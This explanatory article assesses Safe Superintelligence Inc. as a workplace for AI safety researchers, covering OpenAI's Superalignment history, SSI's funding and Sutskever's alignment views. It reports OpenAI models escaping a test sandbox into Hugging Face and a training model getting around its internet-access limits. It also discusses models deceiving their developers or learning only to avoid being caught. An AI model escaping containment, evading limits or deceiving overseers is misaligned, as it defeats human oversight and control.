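# Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a workplace for AI safety researchers

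## How SSI came out of OpenAI and what it is

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its one declared aim is to build a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. It plans to sell nothing until it has built one. It keeps its research secret, even though investors have put billions of dollars into the company.

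This makes SSI an odd employer in its field. Most people in industry who work on the dangers of advanced AI are at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train and sell the most capable models. SSI argues that a lab with no customers can protect safety work in a way those companies can't. Outsiders have trouble checking this because SSI has published little about itself. Much of what follows comes from journalists, court testimony and inference.

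AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. At frontier labs, some test new models before release, for instance by checking whether a model will help a user break into a computer network. Others work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Capabilities researchers try to make the systems able to do more. Both groups need computing power, or "compute", which is scarce. Testing whether a training method keeps a large model honest usually requires training a large model, and management decides whether the chips are used for that, for serving customers or for training the next product.

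### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, announced that they would lead a new team together. The team would work on the safety of AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. Other staff would continue to work on the safety of existing models like ChatGPT.

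In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail for a superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to align its more capable successors.

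To trust such a system, the team first had to learn how to train and check it. The team planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and to study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks nobody can. It would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems in a model's internal workings. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them.

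So the plan relied mostly on compute, and OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to it over four years. OpenAI also set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problem. It said it would share the results broadly and that it saw helping to align other companies' models as part of the job.

Ten months later the team was gone. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to its promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It had an ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reassessments, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that others including Mira Murati,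 then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Nobody had defined the 20 percent either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, the actual allocation was between 1 and 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. On a generous reading, that is consistent with the last of these schedules, but OpenAI closed the team before any larger share was due.

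Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Some sources feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested equity from former staff who criticized it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never used it and was fixing the paperwork. The claim that OpenAI broke its promise still seems well supported, because Leike complained about compute under his own name and no source disputed the shortfall.

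Why it did so is less clear. Five sources told Kahn that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for it. Another said the trouble went back to the team's first days. The reason matters for judging SSI. If product launches used up the compute, a lab without products removes the cause. If the team's access depended on a powerful ally in management, the remedy is a boss who cares about the work, and a lab can have one with or without products.

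### Two departures

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal and told Altman he was fired. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had written a 52-page document for the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

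Sutskever expected the staff to take Altman's firing calmly, but hundreds of them threatened to leave. Within days he reversed his position and wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he also threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He later testified that he had signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Altman came back and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work and had no further access to the Superalignment team's research, though he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024.

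Sutskever's testimony only partly supports the common account of his split with Altman as a fight over safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), for example, describes Sutskever defending a cautious nonprofit against a chief executive in a hurry to make money. Sutskever did testify that Altman's conduct did not help toward any grand goal, including the creation of safe AI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* also reports that he called Superalignment's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". But his case against Altman was mainly about honesty, and he told the court that the consensus had been to turn OpenAI into a for-profit because donations alone would not buy a big enough computer.

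In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever explained his departure from OpenAI by saying that he "had a big new vision" and that it suited a new company better, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* (2025). He said SSI was there to do "a new and different kind of research" but declined to elaborate. He did not give safety as his reason for leaving.

The complaint about safety came from Leike, who left in the same week of May 2024 as Sutskever. That Friday he wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to him and that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes. The approach they described leaned toward testing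 the models OpenAI was then developing and away from theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe, which was roughly Superalignment's purpose. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

Leike then joined Anthropic, as The American Bazaar (2025) notes. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and it sells its Claude models in competition with OpenAI. Although Leike had blamed shiny products at OpenAI, he moved to another company that makes them. Sutskever, who had led the same team with him and had talked about a research vision, started a lab that has no products. Leike's choice suggests that he objected to OpenAI's priorities and not to selling AI as such, though this is a guess based on what he did.

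### The founding statement

Sutskever announced SSI on June 19, 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever's partners were Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Gross, who had been an AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The founding statement on SSI's website is a little over two hundred words long and also serves as a job advertisement. It is still the main document available to a safety researcher weighing an offer.

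SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product", meaning that it plans to go directly to a safe superintelligence without releasing any products first. The company also uses "SSI" for the superintelligence it wants to build, but here the name always means the company. Frontier labs frequently release new models and sell access to them, so their safety testers work toward launch dates. SSI plans only one launch and has given no public date for it.

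SSI also promises "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Any small company can say it lacks bureaucracy, but the promise about product cycles has more substance. A researcher at a lab with customers can spend much of the year preparing the next model for release and have to put off questions about systems that don't exist yet.

The founders' statement most relevant to people who shared Leike's complaint is that SSI's business model means safety, security and progress are "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This is a good deal stronger than a promise to care about safety, because it rests on the company's business model, which for now doesn't make money. But the claim covers only short-term pressures. SSI has investors, whom the founders describe as aligned with its goal, and investors normally want a return eventually.

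SSI wants a "lean, cracked" (extremely skilled) team of engineers and researchers who work on superintelligence "and nothing else". The founders mention no separate safety department. They treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, and they intend to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Anyone who joins SSI to work on safety is therefore also helping it quickly build the most powerful AI system in the world.

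In the 2023 Superalignment announcement, Sutskever and Leike gave a share of compute, a deadline, a list of research methods and a commitment to share results. When Sutskever and his new partners announced SSI less than a year later, in 2024, they gave none of these. The omission may be sensible, since OpenAI broke its 20 percent compute pledge, and a founder who runs the whole company needs a written quota less than a team leader who must ask for chips. But outsiders could tell that OpenAI had broken its pledge because it had named a number, and SSI has given its staff and the public no such number to hold it to.

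### SSI in late 2026

Sutskever has been chief executive since the summer of 2025, when Gross left and Levy became president. In a message to staff and investors, posted in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote that the technical team continues to report to him. A safety researcher there works under someone who once led a safety team himself, and does not have to persuade managers who put customers first to provide compute. This arrangement also makes the company depend heavily on one person's judgment. Sutskever still owns part of OpenAI, a competitor that sells products, and he valued that stake at about $7 billion in his May 2026 testimony.

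The company has offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Tel Aviv. Its size is uncertain, and the figures in circulation measure different things:

- Press coverage of its March 2025 funding round gave about 20 employees.
- On July 28, 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), found 33 people linked to SSI on the networking site LinkedIn. That leaves out anyone who doesn't list the job there.
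- In August 2026 Globes wrote that Sutskever had hired over 50 people across the two offices. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), from a company that publishes forecasts, also has roughly 50.

The best current estimate is that SSI has around 50 people, counting everyone, whatever they work on. That is about twice the size of the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it.

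Compute should constrain SSI less than it did. In July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment by Nvidia and a partnership that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In the joint press release from NVIDIA (2026), Sutskever said that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". The companies wrote that Nvidia had gained "rare access" to that research before committing. They did not describe the research or say how SSI will divide the new machines between safety work and everything else.

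FutureSearch (2026) found that as of November 14, 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product or paper and had given no public demonstration of its research. In late August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said that SSI planned to launch its first language model by early the following week. Some AI experts claimed that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, but SSI did not launch it. In mid-November, FutureSearch estimated a 5 percent chance of any release or demonstration before the end of the year, and none appears to have taken place by early December.

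## Does having no products protect safety work?

SSI's claim that its business model insulates safety work from commercial pressure rests on three premises:

1. Selling products draws computing power, staff and attention away from safety.
2. A lab without products escapes that pressure.
3. SSI will stay without products until it has built a safe superintelligence.

Good evidence shows that products hurt safety work, though having none would fix less than SSI implies. The weakest part of the argument is SSI's plan to go without products, because Sutskever has said he may change it.

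### What products cost

Sutskever has made a financial case for having no products. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how SSI could identify its best ideas without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever answered that his rivals spend much of the money they raise on inference (running finished models for customers). He said they also need engineers and salespeople, and have to devote much of their research to product features. After that, he said, the difference in what is left for research "becomes a lot smaller".

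The gap in research spending between SSI and the big labs may still be large, even without counting inference. Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. That was more each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever responded that the big labs split this money among many lines of work, and that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest possible computer. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, was trained on two graphics chips.

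For a safety researcher, the size of the budget matters as well as safety's share of it. Suppose a safety team at a big lab gets 2 percent of a $5 billion annual budget for experiments, or $100 million. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on compute (an invented figure), it would have to give safety 10 percent to match that amount. It may well give more, but it hasn't published the figure.

Some researchers have left frontier labs over product decisions. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor" and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. That dispute could not arise at a lab with no users. In the same week, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote of constant "pressures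 to set aside what matters most", which may or may not have been commercial.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has made a more detailed complaint about the company. In three and a half years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which dangers OpenAI tests for and what it will do if it finds them. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on October 3, 2026.

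Part of the essay supports SSI's argument, because it describes launches leaving staff little time to think. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 also reports, in a sensational but long account titled *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, that he said people were too busy sprinting to have much chance to consider major changes.

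But Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

The failures he cites happened before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including one it had not yet released, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal test. The Chinese reporter 余 explained in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026) that the models had found weaknesses in the sandbox, the closed-off test environment. OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*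 (2026), the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, though OpenAI had designed it to. 华尔街见闻 reported that it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand.

A lab with no customers could have either of these accidents, because both can happen while training and testing powerful models. SSI is about to do that with ten times its previous compute.

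Robinson's remedies also have little to do with products. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*). He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger systems. He wrote that at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping planes, reactors or the financial system safe. SSI could lack such people too, and neither its founding statement nor the Nvidia announcement describes safeguards of this kind. But it can offer time for careful planning, which is easier when nobody is waiting for a launch.

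OpenAI disputes the charge. A spokesperson said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the week Robinson's essay came out, after the model failed internal safety tests. So even a company that depends on launches can sometimes put safety ahead of one. But shelving a launch doesn't address Robinson's point about accidents during testing.

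### Investors in place of customers

SSI has no customers to please, but it does have investors. Reports differ on how much they have invested. Globes wrote in August 2026 that SSI had raised $7 billion, while FutureSearch found company profiles listing totals of $3 billion, $6 billion and $14.1 billion, the last of which it calls fabricated.

SSI's funding rounds add up to about $8 billion. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. In spring 2025 it raised another $2 billion at $32 billion, over six times the earlier valuation, without having released anything. Sutskever gave Patel the same $3 billion total in November 2025. Nvidia then reportedly invested $5 billion in July 2026. That figure is the least certain because, as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* points out, the two companies announced a "substantial" investment without giving a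 sum. They also didn't disclose a new valuation.

Greenoaks led the 2025 round, and the other investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Investors who bought in at a $32 billion valuation make money only if SSI becomes worth more than that, and SSI will eventually need income to justify the price. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself".

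Some investors may be losing patience. Globes reported in August 2026 that some were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward launching a product. The report is plausible but weak evidence, because Globes presented the claim as an estimate without saying whose, and the same article repeated a launch rumor that turned out to be wrong.

Nvidia has a different interest because it sells chips. Globes expects SSI to pay the investment back by buying Nvidia's processors. According to The Decoder, SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before the deal, so Nvidia also won a customer from a rival. Nvidia can profit even if SSI never launches anything, which suits a lab that wants to be left alone. But it earns more when SSI buys more computing power, so it has a reason to want SSI to train larger systems whether or not the safety work is ready.

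The deal also gives SSI's staff another task. Nvidia and SSI announced that they would work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, using SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI". This may take little time, but it is work for a commercial partner, and SSI is a small company whose founders promised a team with a single task.

### Refusing Meta

The best evidence that SSI can resist commercial pressure is from 2025, when Meta offered to buy the whole company while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. Sutskever told Patel that he said no, but that his cofounder Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, "in some sense said yes". Gross left for Meta in June 2025. Sutskever said that the move let Gross "enjoy a lot of near-term liquidity", meaning money he could spend soon, and that nobody else from SSI went to Meta.

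A founder who turns down an offer on that scale probably isn't in it for a quick sale. The refusal also kept the staff out of a company that sells AI products, at least for now. But Gross's departure points to a pressure that having no products doesn't remove. Rivals can offer SSI's staff money now, while shares in a company with no revenue may take many years to pay out, if they ever do. This account comes from Sutskever, who had a reason to play down the loss of a cofounder. Patel had suggested to him that Gross's exit might reflect a lack of breakthroughs.

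### How long the money could last

SSI's other defense is the size of its funding. Its $8 billion comes to about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 people. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) argues that this gives SSI an enormous amount of time before its money runs out and lets it keep its research away from short-term commercial pressure.

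How long SSI's money will last depends on its spending, which it doesn't publish. The figures below are illustrative and assume that SSI still has the full $8 billion at the end of 2026, which is generous after two and a half years of work, and that it raises and earns nothing more.

| Assumed spending per year | How long $8 billion lasts | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 16 years | late 2042 |
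| $1 billion | 8 years | late 2034 |
| $2 billion | 4 years | late 2030 |
| $5 billion | about 19 months | mid-2028 |

The last row is at the low end of Patel's estimates for a big lab's yearly experiments. Salaries alone would keep SSI near or above the top of the table, but a tenfold increase in compute could move it well down.

Sutskever told Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, which means between late 2030 and late 2045. If SSI spent $2 billion a year, it would run out of money around the earliest of those dates. To last until 2045, it would have to spend only about $420 million a year. Otherwise it will need to go back to investors or start earning revenue, and in either case investors or customers will want to know what it has to sell.

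SSI is protected from the quarterly competition for compute that Superalignment lost to other parts of OpenAI, and may stay protected for several years. That is very useful to a researcher with a three-year project, but less reassuring to someone who thinks the hard part of alignment will come later, when SSI may be running low on money and the systems will be more dangerous.

### Whether SSI will stay without products

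In June 2024 the founders presented the straight shot as settled. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether it was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe". He saw a lot of merit in the plan, because a company in the market has to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. But he also gave two reasons SSI might change course.

One reason was practical: by his own forecast, building superintelligence could take two decades. The other was that he sees great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people can see what it does. He thinks reading an essay about AI has nothing like the same effect.

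Later in the interview Sutskever went further, saying that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that most people, including most AI developers, can't imagine very powerful AI. Once they see it, he expects governments and the public to want to act, and AI companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety. He added that this change of mind might affect SSI's plans. If SSI does release something early, Sutskever may defend it on safety grounds. A researcher who joined to get away from launches could find it hard to argue with that defense, or to tell whether the release was actually meant to please investors.

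Sutskever said that he would release a system gradually even under the straight shot, and that the only question was what to release first. This fits SSI's founding promise if the first release is a superintelligence. A gradual release would still bring customers and incidents, along with most of the other distractions the company set out to avoid.

In the July 2026 press release, eight months after the interview, NVIDIA and SSI still described SSI as a "straight-shot SSI lab", so the original plan officially stands. But that wording is from the standard company description at the end of the release and closely follows the founding statement. Sutskever's own answers are probably a better guide to his thinking.

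The false launch rumor, which Gavin Baker had started on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, followed a month later. Globes also reported that a senior researcher at the University of Toronto had written on X about getting access to a model from an anonymous company, though nothing public tied that model to SSI. SSI had never announced a launch. The episode shows an investor publicly raising expectations of a launch, a mild form of the pressure SSI says it avoids, but it reveals little about SSI's plans.

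FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that SSI would show anything in 2026 from 38 percent in August to 8 percent in a later update, and then to 5 percent. It gives a 42 percent chance that SSI releases nothing by the end of 2028, a 30 percent chance that a research publication or demonstration comes first, and a 28 percent chance that the first release is something people could use, most likely a hosted model or access for software developers.

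These forecasts are one company's judgment, based on very little evidence. The page with the 8 percent figure also misdates the Patel interview to July 2026, so it presents Sutskever's softer position as new when it was almost a year old. Still, the forecasts fit SSI's record. SSI will probably have no products for the next two years, but this is far from certain.

### What safety researchers get from products

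Products also help safety work, most obviously by bringing in revenue. A company that sells AI can spend its income on alignment research, although it may choose not to, while SSI has to pay for all of its research with investors' money. Sutskever expects the big companies to earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, even if their current methods stall.

Products also give researchers failures to study. Patel told Sutskever that he couldn't think of another engineering field where people had made something safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Planes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find. He argued that in both cases people used the systems, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. A safety researcher at a frontier lab can see how a model behaves with a huge number of users, many of whom will try things no tester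 thought of.

Robinson thinks this method has reached its limit, because a severe enough failure leaves no chance to try again. According to 华尔街见闻, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, responded to the essay by saying that aviation developed slowly enough to learn its safety lessons through heavy losses, but that AI doesn't have that much time. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, said that iterative deployment perhaps made sense in the days of GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020.

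Patel and Robinson can both be right. Researchers can learn a lot from a weak model's failures, which usually do little harm, but a superintelligence's first serious failure might leave no chance to recover. That is a reason to learn as much as possible from models while they are still weak, and under the straight shot SSI would release none of them.

Sutskever's description of the eventual release makes the lack of earlier products more worrying. He compared a newly finished superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to work but doesn't know very much yet. He expects it to go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error. SSI's researchers would then be watching one of their systems make mistakes in the outside world for the first time, and it would be the most powerful system they had built.

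SSI's researchers can study other companies' models in the meantime, since anyone can use the ones on sale. But Sutskever told Patel that the main thing that sets SSI apart is its technical approach, and the more its systems differ from Claude or ChatGPT, the less its researchers can learn from the ways those models fail.

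## What counts as safety research at SSI

When Sutskever announced the company, he said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", the usual term at internet companies for content moderation. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes the remark and objects that it sets the bar too low, questioning whether a system is still safe if it perpetuates racial bias, makes up answers or deceives its users.

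SSI can put off work on bias while it has no users. Deception is harder to put off, because a model that has learned to tell users what they want to hear may do the same to the developers checking whether it is dangerous. So SSI could have a place for a specialist in model deception, but probably not for one in hate speech.

The founding statement from Safe Superintelligence adds that the company works on safety and capabilities "in tandem". Frontier labs usually divide the work more, with one group training a model and another trying to make it misbehave and reporting to whoever decides on the release. The testers didn't build the model, so they have less reason to defend it, and their findings can delay a launch, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. But management can deny a separate team resources, as OpenAI did with Superalignment.

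SSI has not described a separate safety team. A safety researcher there would probably have more say in how a system is designed but less independence in objecting to it, because objections would go to the colleagues who designed it and ultimately to Sutskever. This is a guess based on the founding statement, and SSI may have internal reviewers it has never mentioned.

### Sutskever's account of alignment

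Sutskever discussed alignment at some length in his November 2025 interview with Patel. Much of what he said was about what AI companies in general should do, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than of SSI's research plan.

Sutskever started from the observation that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. Patel split this into two problems: models need far more examples than people do, and it is harder to teach them what you want. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn. Sutskever attributed this to a value function the teenager already has, a running sense of how well things are going, which he said is very robust in people.

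People learn mathematics and programming well, even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them, as it might have for good eyesight or balance. Sutskever concluded that people probably just have a better way of learning, and that a machine could have it too. He said he has "a lot of opinions" about how, but couldn't discuss them freely.

He then suggested that alignment is hard because a model's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to act on them, and that both may be cases of unreliable generalization. For example, developers might train a model to be honest in ten thousand situations they can check, but they also need it to be honest in situations they never imagined, including some where it understands far more than they do. During training, a model that has only learned not to get caught lying can look identical to one that has learned not to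 lie.

Better generalization wouldn't be enough to distinguish a model that had learned to behave well from one that had learned not to get caught, because both would apply what they had learned more reliably. Sutskever said that questions about what much better generalization would do are "right now still unanswerable".

It also matters what the system cares about. Sutskever suggests building an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning beings that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than building an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient itself. He argued that people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and that this gives rise to empathy, even for animals.

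Patel objected that trillions of AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, so this is an odd goal for anyone who wants humans to stay in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time came.

The comparison with animals should worry people more than it reassures them. Humans feel for animals but also farm them by the billion. An AI that cared about people only that much would not be safe in any useful sense. Sutskever also assumed that the AI would be sentient, though nobody knows whether it would be.

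Sutskever also doesn't know how to give a system such a concern. He told Patel that it is easy to imagine how evolution made people like the smell of food, because smell is a chemical signal that the genome can connect to reward. No sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to work out what other people think, and yet nearly everyone cares about the answer. Sutskever had considered whether the genome points to a fixed place in the brain, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. AI developers have much the same problem, since they want a system to care about something it must first work out for itself.

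His other proposals were less developed. He said "the whole problem is the power" and that he would like the power of the strongest superintelligence to be "somehow capped", though he wasn't sure how. If a powerful enough system pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly, he said, "we might not like the results". He added that developers should perhaps avoid building an agent that endlessly pursues one reward, since people tire of a reward and move on to another. He also thought a superintelligence could be narrow and still useful.

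He had changed his mind about letting people see AI gradually, an approach that depends partly on how other people behave. He expects rival companies to cooperate on safety as AI becomes visibly stronger, and he pointed to a small first step by OpenAI and Anthropic. He also expects their alignment strategies to converge. That may happen, but an SSI researcher can't do much to bring it about while the company shows nothing.

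When Patel asked what SSI would do differently, Sutskever said he had some promising ideas about generalization and wanted to find out whether they were right. He called it "an attempt." By July 2026 the company sounded more confident. Its joint press release with NVIDIA described two years of work on a research direction toward "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. No public evidence supports this description. NVIDIA saw some of the research before it invested, but a chipmaker can decide that a method is worth scaling up without learning whether the resulting system is aligned.

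The value of SSI's safety work also depends on whether Sutskever was right when he told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". If he was, many safety techniques for today's models may not work on whatever replaces them, and SSI's staff will have a head start. If not, other labs could reach superintelligence with descendants of today's models while SSI's researchers study the alignment of a system nobody else is building. Rival models have improved a great deal in the year since he said this, but that doesn't settle the question, because he also predicted continued improvement.

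### Three imagined applicants

Applicants can learn little from SSI's job advertisements about what it counts as safety research. *Safe Superintelligence Internship 2027–2028* (Wang, 2026), a guide on the website of a company that offers students remote work projects, reports that SSI has advertised only one role, "Member of Technical Staff", at a base salary of $100,000 to $500,000. The role called for skill in distributed systems and large-scale training, the engineering needed to train one model across many chips. SSI had no openings in July 2026, and the job board of the investor Andreessen Horowitz listed none in September.

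The founders have said more about the character they look for in candidates than about specialties. Gross, then still at SSI, said in 2024 that they spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character" and cared more about extraordinary ability than credentials (Business Day, 2024).

A researcher who studies how models generalize has the clearest place at SSI, because Sutskever said the ideas it is testing are about "understanding generalization." It is unclear whether this person would do safety research, such as finding out why a model stays honest on easy questions but turns dishonest on hard ones, or mainly capabilities research, such as finding out how a model could learn to program from a hundredth of the examples. Sutskever spent a good part of the interview on the latter kind of learning. It would help an applicant to ask which of these the team has worked on in the past year.

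It is uncertain whether SSI's safety research includes interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. The founding statement doesn't mention it, and neither did Sutskever when he discussed alignment with Patel, although it was part of the Superalignment plan. Wang lists it among SSI's research areas but says the list is inferred from the company's mission, Sutskever's talks and press reports, so it shouldn't count as evidence. Still, Sutskever's theory of empathy suggests something an interpretability researcher could investigate, namely whether a model represents itself and other beings with the same internal machinery, and whether it treats those beings better when it does.

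Of the safety researchers who might join SSI, those who design tests for dangerous behavior have the least information about what their job would be. Other young labs advertise this work openly. Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) describes a safety lead at a developer of open-weight models, who would be in charge of attacking the company's own models to find "failure modes across security, misuse, and alignment gaps" and would work with the alignment team to turn the findings into safeguards. SSI uses the same job title but doesn't describe any such duties. It must need some tests, since it can't know that safety is ahead of capabilities without measuring both. But it has no regular launches to test for, and it hasn't said that a bad result would stop a training run. An applicant for this work should ask who reads the results and what happened the last time one was alarming.

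### Objections to SSI's approach

The most obvious risk in treating safety and capabilities as one problem is that safety research turns into capabilities research. Sutskever regards poor generalization as the most fundamental weakness of current models. Whoever fixes it will immediately have a much more capable learner, and may find out only later whether it is aligned. Something similar happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike helped develop as safety research and which then made ChatGPT a far more useful product. It isn't clear that anyone at SSI is responsible for noticing when safety work starts to contribute more to capabilities than to safety.

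The best reply is that safety has to be designed in from the start. If a model's dangerous tendencies come from the way it learns, a team that arrives after training may only teach it to hide them. Similarly, a reactor whose physics slows the reaction as it overheats is safer than one that depends on an alarm. This argument is stronger as a case for having safety researchers help design a system than as a case against having separate testers. Nuclear plants, Sutskever's own comparison, rely on both sound design and inspectors who don't answer to the designers. SSI has not described any equivalent to those inspectors.

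Outsiders also can't check SSI's promise that safety will always stay ahead. The company hasn't said what "ahead" means or named a test that a system must pass before training continues. In its defense, nobody has a good measure of whether a superintelligence would be aligned, and an arbitrary threshold could give false comfort. SSI's staff may be able to judge well enough whether safety is ahead, but then the promise depends on them speaking up and Sutskever listening.

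Another objection is that SSI adds a competitor to a race that many safety researchers want to slow down. It intends to advance capabilities as fast as possible, and its success could push competitors to go faster even if it kept its methods secret. Sutskever told Patel that when one company releases an AI that learns like a person, its rivals won't know how it works, but they will know that something different is possible.

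He answers, in effect, that the race will have several winners, because he expects a number of these systems to appear at roughly the same time. He thinks things could go well, "at least for quite some time", if the first ones care about sentient life. On this view, adding another careful developer could do more good than slightly slowing the race. But that is true only if SSI's system turns out safer than the others, and any lab founded on promises about safety, as OpenAI was, can make the same argument.

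Patel doubted that the gains would be shared so evenly. He argued that the first company with such a learner could put copies to work in every job in the economy and pool what they learned. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that companies would specialize. If Patel is right, the reward for coming first is enormous, and a lab in SSI's position would find it very hard to wait for its safety work to catch up.

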